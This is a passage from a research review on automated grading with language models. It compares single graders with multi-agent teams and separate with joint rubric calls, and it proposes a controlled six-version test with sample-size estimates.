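The team led in five of the six rows, but by no more than 1.8 points, and by a simple unpaired calculation each of those leads is within sampling error. The only difference clearly larger than chance is the team's 7.7-point loss to Mistral Large alone on consistency. Qian and colleagues report results for only some of the single models on each judgment, and none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own. The small leads could come from giving the hardest cases to a stronger model.

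More discussion did not help much either. On relevance, accuracy was 49.4% with one round of discussion, 49.5% with two and 48.5% with three.

A mixed team offers some protection against choosing a bad model when nobody knows which is best. Llama 3 judged relevance correctly only 22.8% of the time, and all its errors were too generous, yet the team that included it reached 49.5%. But a teacher with a few dozen human-scored texts could probably spot such a poor grader and leave it out.

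### The comparisons side by side

The table gives the single grader's result and then the agents'. The AutoSCORE rows cover one task where the method improved grading and one where it made grading worse.

| Study | Task | Division of labour | Model | Result | Cost of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idowu and Almasoud | 450 school essays | Three specialists and a chairman with veto and capping rules | GPT-5.1, few-shot | QWK 0.717 → 0.745 | 4 calls instead of 1 |
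| Wang and colleagues | 1,785 school essays | One agent extracts evidence, another scores | Llama 3.1 70B | QWK 0.428 → 0.575 | 2 calls instead of 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | About 1,850 biology answers | One agent extracts evidence, another scores | Llama 3.1 70B | QWK 0.704 → 0.660 | 2 calls instead of 1 |
| Jordán and colleagues | 48 GRE practice essays | Five trait agents and an orchestrator | Gemma 3 27B | QWK 0.613 → 0.766 | 6 calls instead of 1 |
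| Croxford and colleagues | 40 clinical summaries | High and low scorers discuss, an orchestrator decides | o3-mini, zero-shot | Intraclass correlation 0.803 → 0.768 | 16 cents a run instead of 2 |
| Qian and colleagues | 1,600 news summaries, relevance | Several models score, then discuss | Mixed, from 2024 | Exact match 47.7% → 49.5% | About two rounds of several calls instead of 1 call |
| Qian and colleagues | The same summaries, consistency | Several models score, then discuss | Mixed, from 2024 | Exact match 55.9% → 48.2% | About two rounds of several calls instead of 1 call |

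Using several agents helped most when the rubric had several distinct parts and the system handled them separately. It helped little or made grading worse when there was only one thing to count, or when every agent judged the same text and then discussed it. The number of calls does not explain the difference, since with the same model, AutoSCORE's second call greatly improved grading on essays but made it worse on biology answers.

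The pattern is tentative because the evidence for gains on essays includes one test with only 48 essays and another in which the overall gain could be due to chance. Most of the models tested are also old or small. The most recent, GPT-5.1, had a modest overall gain from agents.

If the pattern holds, it is not encouraging for a decision tree that grades reflections, because that task is more like counting elements in a biology answer than judging an essay's argument, organization and grammar.

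## Separate calls, separate roles or better questions as the source of any gain

Replacing a single grader with a tree of agents changes four things at once. The model answers different questions, answers each in a separate call, and may take on a different role in each call, while a fixed rule, rather than the model, sets the score. Comparing the two complete systems measures only the combined effect of these changes, so it can't show how much each contributed to any gain.

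Suppose a tree of agents matches human scores 3 percentage points less often than a single grader. The tree's questions may have raised agreement by 2 points while the separate calls lowered it by 5. A single call containing the tree's questions would then be the best design, but nobody tested it. Or the questions may have lowered agreement by 3 points and the other changes had no effect, in which case the teacher should drop the tree. Two settings for each of the four parts make sixteen possible systems, and Li and colleagues tested two of them.

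Few researchers have changed one part at a time. Most of those who have done so tested separate calls.

### Verdicts that depend on the other criteria

A grader that judges several criteria in one call should give each the verdict it would give that criterion alone. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) writes this condition as

$$M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R')[r],$$

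where $M$ is the model, $c$ is the conversation to be judged, and $R$ and $R'$ are any two lists of criteria that both contain $r$. When the verdict on $r$ changes with the rest of the list, the paper calls it *rubric interference*.

One test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes/no criteria written for each one. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in separate and joint calls on 88.7% of criteria, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Rerunning the same evaluation changed at most 2% of verdicts, so random variation explains little of this. (The researchers ran their evaluations with random sampling off, which probably helped the reruns agree.)

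The 36% is less bad than it sounds because it counts only conversations where every criterion matched, and each conversation had up to ten. If single criteria matched 88.7% of the time and mismatches were scattered at random, all ten would match only $0.887^{10}$, or 30%, of the time, while three yes/no questions would all match about 70% of the time. The test set was also small, at a tenth of 500 conversations, so 36% is probably 18 out of 50.

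Longer lists caused more interference. On ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. A tree with three questions should therefore cause less interference than a long checklist. Reordering the criteria or adding others from unrelated conversations also changed verdicts.

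These results don't show which verdicts are right. The researchers trained models to bring their joint verdicts into line with their separate ones, and chose the separate ones as the anchor because they are stable. They acknowledge that separate judgment is "not infallible" and that related criteria may provide useful context. Their only outside check on HealthBench was agreement with another model, GPT-4.1. Separate verdicts agreed with it slightly more often for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and joint verdicts did for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training made Qwen3-8B more consistent but lowered its joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 from 77.3% to 73.1%.

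### Comparisons with human judgments

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared single-call and separate-call grading with human judgments. Annotators read 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages and chose the better reply, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models made the same choices, with all five criteria in one call or one criterion per call, and with or without a written reason before each verdict.

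When models were not asked for reasons, separate calls lowered macro-F1 by only 0.2 points on average. When they were asked for reasons, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all twelve models did worse. Asking for reasons lowered macro-F1 by 1.5 points in separate calls but raised it by 1.4 in joint calls. The effect of separating the criteria therefore depended on whether the models were asked for reasons, which a comparison of two complete systems would not have shown.

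The gain from writing reasons in joint calls came from three weak models that often failed to give a readable verdict. They gained 7.0 points on average, partly because they gave readable verdicts more often when they also wrote reasons. The averages imply that the other nine models lost about half a point. Unreadable verdicts are less likely to explain the loss in separate calls, since it remained when Mikhailov and colleagues left out the models that had many of them.

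These results warrant some caution because only one annotator labelled each pair and each model ran once per condition. The researchers also chose their prompts by how well they worked in joint calls on the same data, which may have given joint calls a small advantage.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Multi-Crit*, a benchmark in which models compare pairs of replies to questions about images, using up to five criteria such as logic and conciseness. It contains 1,000 human judgments on open-ended tasks and 425 on reasoning tasks. Judging all the criteria in one call instead of separate calls lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 69.6% to 64.9% on the open-ended tasks and from 69.8% to 63.2% on the reasoning tasks. GPT-5's accuracy rose by about 2 points on each. By a simple unpaired calculation, GPT-4o's losses are larger than chance would usually produce, but chance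 could easily explain GPT-5's gains.

Xiong and colleagues also looked at cases where people preferred one reply on one criterion and the other reply on another. On the open-ended tasks, GPT-4o recognized some such conflict in 66% of these cases when it judged each criterion in a separate call, but in only 39% when it judged the criteria together in one call. They attribute the difference to the model reading its earlier verdicts before giving the next one, which makes later verdicts drift towards earlier ones. In one example, o4-mini judged in separate calls that one reply was more complete and the other more factual. In a joint call it preferred the more complete reply on both criteria, and its comments on factuality repeated its complaint about completeness.

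Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison is the closest to ordinary grading, because the models judged single texts against written criteria. Three inexpensive models each gave 5,003 verdicts on essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and dialogues, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. Using one call raised accuracy by 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

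The first two gains came entirely from the collection of essays by learners of English. Without those essays, joint calls were 0.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than separate calls for the two models, and both differences could be due to chance. On the essays, joint calls raised accuracy by about 6 points, perhaps because the models graded less harshly. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores were on average 1.28 levels too low in separate calls and 1.05 too low in joint calls. With joint calls, its accuracy on one trait, cohesion, fell by 12 points, although its overall accuracy rose.

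The study also shows why a comparison needs repeated runs. Switching between separate and joint calls changed about 23% of Luna's verdicts on a sample of texts. But repeating the joint call changed 14%, so more than half of the apparent effect could have been ordinary variation between runs. The same was true of the other two models.

The table gives accuracy in separate calls minus accuracy in joint calls, so a positive number favours separate calls.

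| Study | Reference | Model and condition | Separate minus joint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-8B | −4.4 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | −2.4 |
| | | Qwen3-14B | +0.6 |
| | | Qwen3-32B | +1.5 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | People | Twelve models, no reasons | −0.2 (macro-F1) |
| | | Twelve models, with reasons | −3.0 (macro-F1) |
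| Xiong and colleagues | People | GPT-4o, open-ended and reasoning | +4.7 and +6.6 |
| | | o4-mini, open-ended and reasoning | +0.9 and +5.2 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro, open-ended and reasoning | −3.4 and +2.1 |
| | | GPT-5, open-ended and reasoning | −1.9 and −2.2 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | People | GPT-5.6 Luna | −1.5 |
| | | Gemini 3.8 Flash | −1.4 |
| | | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.3 |

### Why the results differ

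One likely reason is how often the criteria conflict. A model that drifts towards the same verdict on every criterion does harm only when the right verdicts differ. Xiong and colleagues deliberately kept pairs with conflicts, which make up 69% of their open-ended items and 87% of their reasoning items. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, annotators preferred different replies on different criteria in only 10% of pairs, so a model that carried its impression from one criterion to the next would often be right.

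How the human labels were collected may also matter. Xiong and colleagues' annotators considered one criterion at a time, while Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators gave all five verdicts on a pair together. If people's impressions on one criterion affect their verdicts on others, labels collected together will contain this halo effect, and a model that shares it will match them better. Human raters showed the effect more strongly than the typical model on one of Sunkavalli's two sets of English essays, where the two raters' errors on different traits had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47, compared with 0.19 for the model. Separate calls could therefore make a grader fairer while lowering its agreement with human scores.

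Written reasons are another possible explanation. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the reasons were 65 words long in separate calls, against 33 in joint calls. The reasons in separate calls did most harm to verdicts on truthfulness, where annotators chose a tie 72% of the time. A model that has to write a paragraph about truthfulness alone may report a difference that people would ignore. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by limiting the length of the reasons.

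The effect of joint calls also depends on the model. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, joint calls lowered performance most for GPT-4o, the model Li and colleagues used, and not at all for GPT-5. Separate calls may have solved a problem that is smaller in newer models, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

In the reflection tree, interference would probably push scores towards the ends of the scale. A model that drifted towards giving the same answer to every question would turn some 1s (yes, no, no) and 2s (yes, yes, no) into 0s and 3s. But Li and colleagues' single grader gave only one score, so no other verdicts could interfere with it. The evidence on joint calls applies to an untested third design, in which one call answers every question in the tree.

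### The price of separate calls

Using separate calls raises the cost by less than the increase in requests suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch's per-criterion runs needed 4.9 times as many requests as the joint runs, but cost 1.82 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna ($1.84 against $1.01) and 1.79 times as much for Gemini. For DeepSeek, they cost 1.56 times as much at list prices and 1.23 times as much on the actual bill, though the bill also reflects a change in the companies that handled the requests.

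Most of the cost comes from the text the models write, including their hidden reasoning, and they must write about every criterion whether the calls are separate or joint. Providers also charge less for instructions that many requests share. Without that discount, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as its joint ones.

A three-question tree with 2.65 calls per reflection might therefore cost well under 2.65 times as much as one call that answers all three questions. The ratio could be higher when the comparison is with a single grader that writes only a score.

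### What a separate role adds

Designers often give each agent a title, such as "content specialist", and describe the agents as colleagues. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) examines whether the agents need to be separate when they all use the same model. At each step, an agent's reply comes from the distribution

$$b(\,\cdot \mid p_i, h),$$

where $b$ is the model, $p_i$ is agent $i$'s instructions and $h$ is the text it can see. If one model receives the same instructions and sees the same text, its reply comes from the same distribution. The paper proves that a single model can reproduce the whole workflow in this way, provided that any tools give fixed results, the routing depends only on the visible text, and the model's randomness is the same in both cases.

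The experiments tested a looser version, in which one model worked through the steps in a single conversation. Each agent's instructions were added as a new message, so the model's input included everything written earlier. GPT-4o mini ran workflows designed by two automatic methods on six sets of coding, maths and question-answering problems.

| Test | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one conversation |
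|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (coding) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (maths) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

With OneFlow, the paper's own method, a single conversation did as well as separate agents or slightly better. With AFlow, the single conversation did worse on four of the six tests, by up to 3.7 points, so saying it "matched" separate agents slightly overstates the result. The single conversation was usually cheaper, but the savings for GPT-4o mini are estimates that assume the provider never processes the same text twice.

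The DROP results suggest that most of the gain comes from working in steps. GPT-4o mini scored 66.2 when it answered directly and 78.9 when it reasoned step by step. AFlow's workflow raised this to 81.1 in one conversation and 83.1 with separate agents. The paper also tested a prompt in which one model plays several personas, which would be direct evidence about the effect of roles. But five of that prompt's six scores, and some of the standard deviations, are identical to those for step-by-step reasoning, so they may be a copying error.

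The mathematical point carries over to grading. Calling the model at node 3 an "agent" cannot change its answer, because only the text in the prompt can. The experimental result carries over less well, partly because none of the six tests involved grading. Node agents also normally see only the reflection and one question, while a single conversation would show node 3 the earlier answers too, and the interference experiments suggest that such text can change a verdict. To keep the questions apart, the program would have to clear the conversation after each one, which would mean making separate calls again.

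A sentence such as "you are a strict assessor of detail" could still change the answers, because it is part of the prompt. That would be an effect of wording, and a single grader could receive the same sentence.

### The questions themselves

Nobody appears to have published a test of replacing the level descriptions with the tree's questions while keeping one model and one call. Wording can have large effects. Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand the criteria, and the expanded criteria lowered agreement with experts far more than separate calls changed accuracy in any of the studies above. The combining rules in *Graph-Structured Rubrics* had smaller effects.

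This evidence makes the questions a plausible source of any real gain from a tree, but it comes from other tasks. A tree's questions could just as easily be worse than the descriptions they replace.

### A fair test

A fair test would change one part at a time, using the same model and the same reflections throughout. Six versions would be enough:

| Version | Scoring guide | Calls | What gives the score |
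|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level descriptions | One | The model |
| B | Tree questions | One for all three | The model |
| C | Tree questions | One for all three | Code |
| D | Tree questions | One for each question | Code |
| E | Tree questions | One for each question | The model, in a further call |
| F | Level descriptions, as "does this deserve at least a 2?" | One for each boundary | Code |

Versions A and D are roughly what Li and colleagues compared. If each letter stands for that version's match rate, the gap between them splits into three parts:

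$$D - A = (B - A) + (C - B) + (D - C).$$

These are the effects of the questions, of routing by code, and of separate calls. B and C can share a call. The model answers the three questions and then gives its own score, and code computes a second score from the same answers. E and F test whether the effects hold elsewhere. If the tree's questions help in one call (B against A) but not in separate calls (D against F), their benefit depends on how the calls are arranged.

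Every version should see the same example reflections, labelled with what that version has to produce, either the overall score or the answer to each question. Either all the prompts should ask for reasons of similar length, or none should ask for reasons. The researchers should also check whether the order of the questions in a joint call affects the answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that a criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests on stories and summaries. To test roles, the researchers could run D again with a role sentence added to each prompt.

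Each version should grade every reflection at least three times, on the same days and with the same model release, because ordinary variation between runs could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the design. The repeated runs would also show whether A, with a majority vote over three calls, does as well as D at about the same cost.

Collecting the human scores needs as much care as writing the prompts. One group of evaluators could give overall scores from the level descriptions while another answers every question in the tree. If the tree's scores agree better with one group and the single grader's scores with the other, the two methods are measuring different things, and the teacher has to decide which one to measure.

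### How many reflections the test needs

What matters in a paired comparison, as before, is the share of reflections that exactly one version gets right. Let $\psi$ be this share of discordant reflections and $\delta$ the true difference in match rates. The number of reflections needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 is the same 5% threshold as before, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a 3-point difference with 15% of reflections discordant,

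$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.15} + 0.84\sqrt{0.15 - 0.0009}\right)^2}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}300.$$

About 196 of these would be discordant, and the better version would be right on about 118 of them and the other on 78.

| True difference | 15% discordant | 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 470 | 780 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 1 point | 11,800 | 19,600 |

Either share is plausible because switching between separate and joint calls changed 12% to 24% of all verdicts in Rao and Callison-Burch's runs. Testing the three parts of the gap separately also makes at least one false result by chance more likely. A stricter threshold that allows for this would raise the figure of 1,300 to about 1,740.

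These numbers assume that the reflections are independent. If each student writes 14 reflections and results for the same student have a correlation of 0.05, the number of reflections needed rises from 1,300 to about 2,150, which would take 154 students. Li and colleagues' data would be enough if people also scored some of the reflections from the other two terms.

The six versions need nine model calls per reflection, or about 35,000 for three runs on 1,300 reflections. At the average price of GPT-5.6 Luna's separate calls in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, that would cost about $13. Paying people to answer three questions about each reflection would cost far more.
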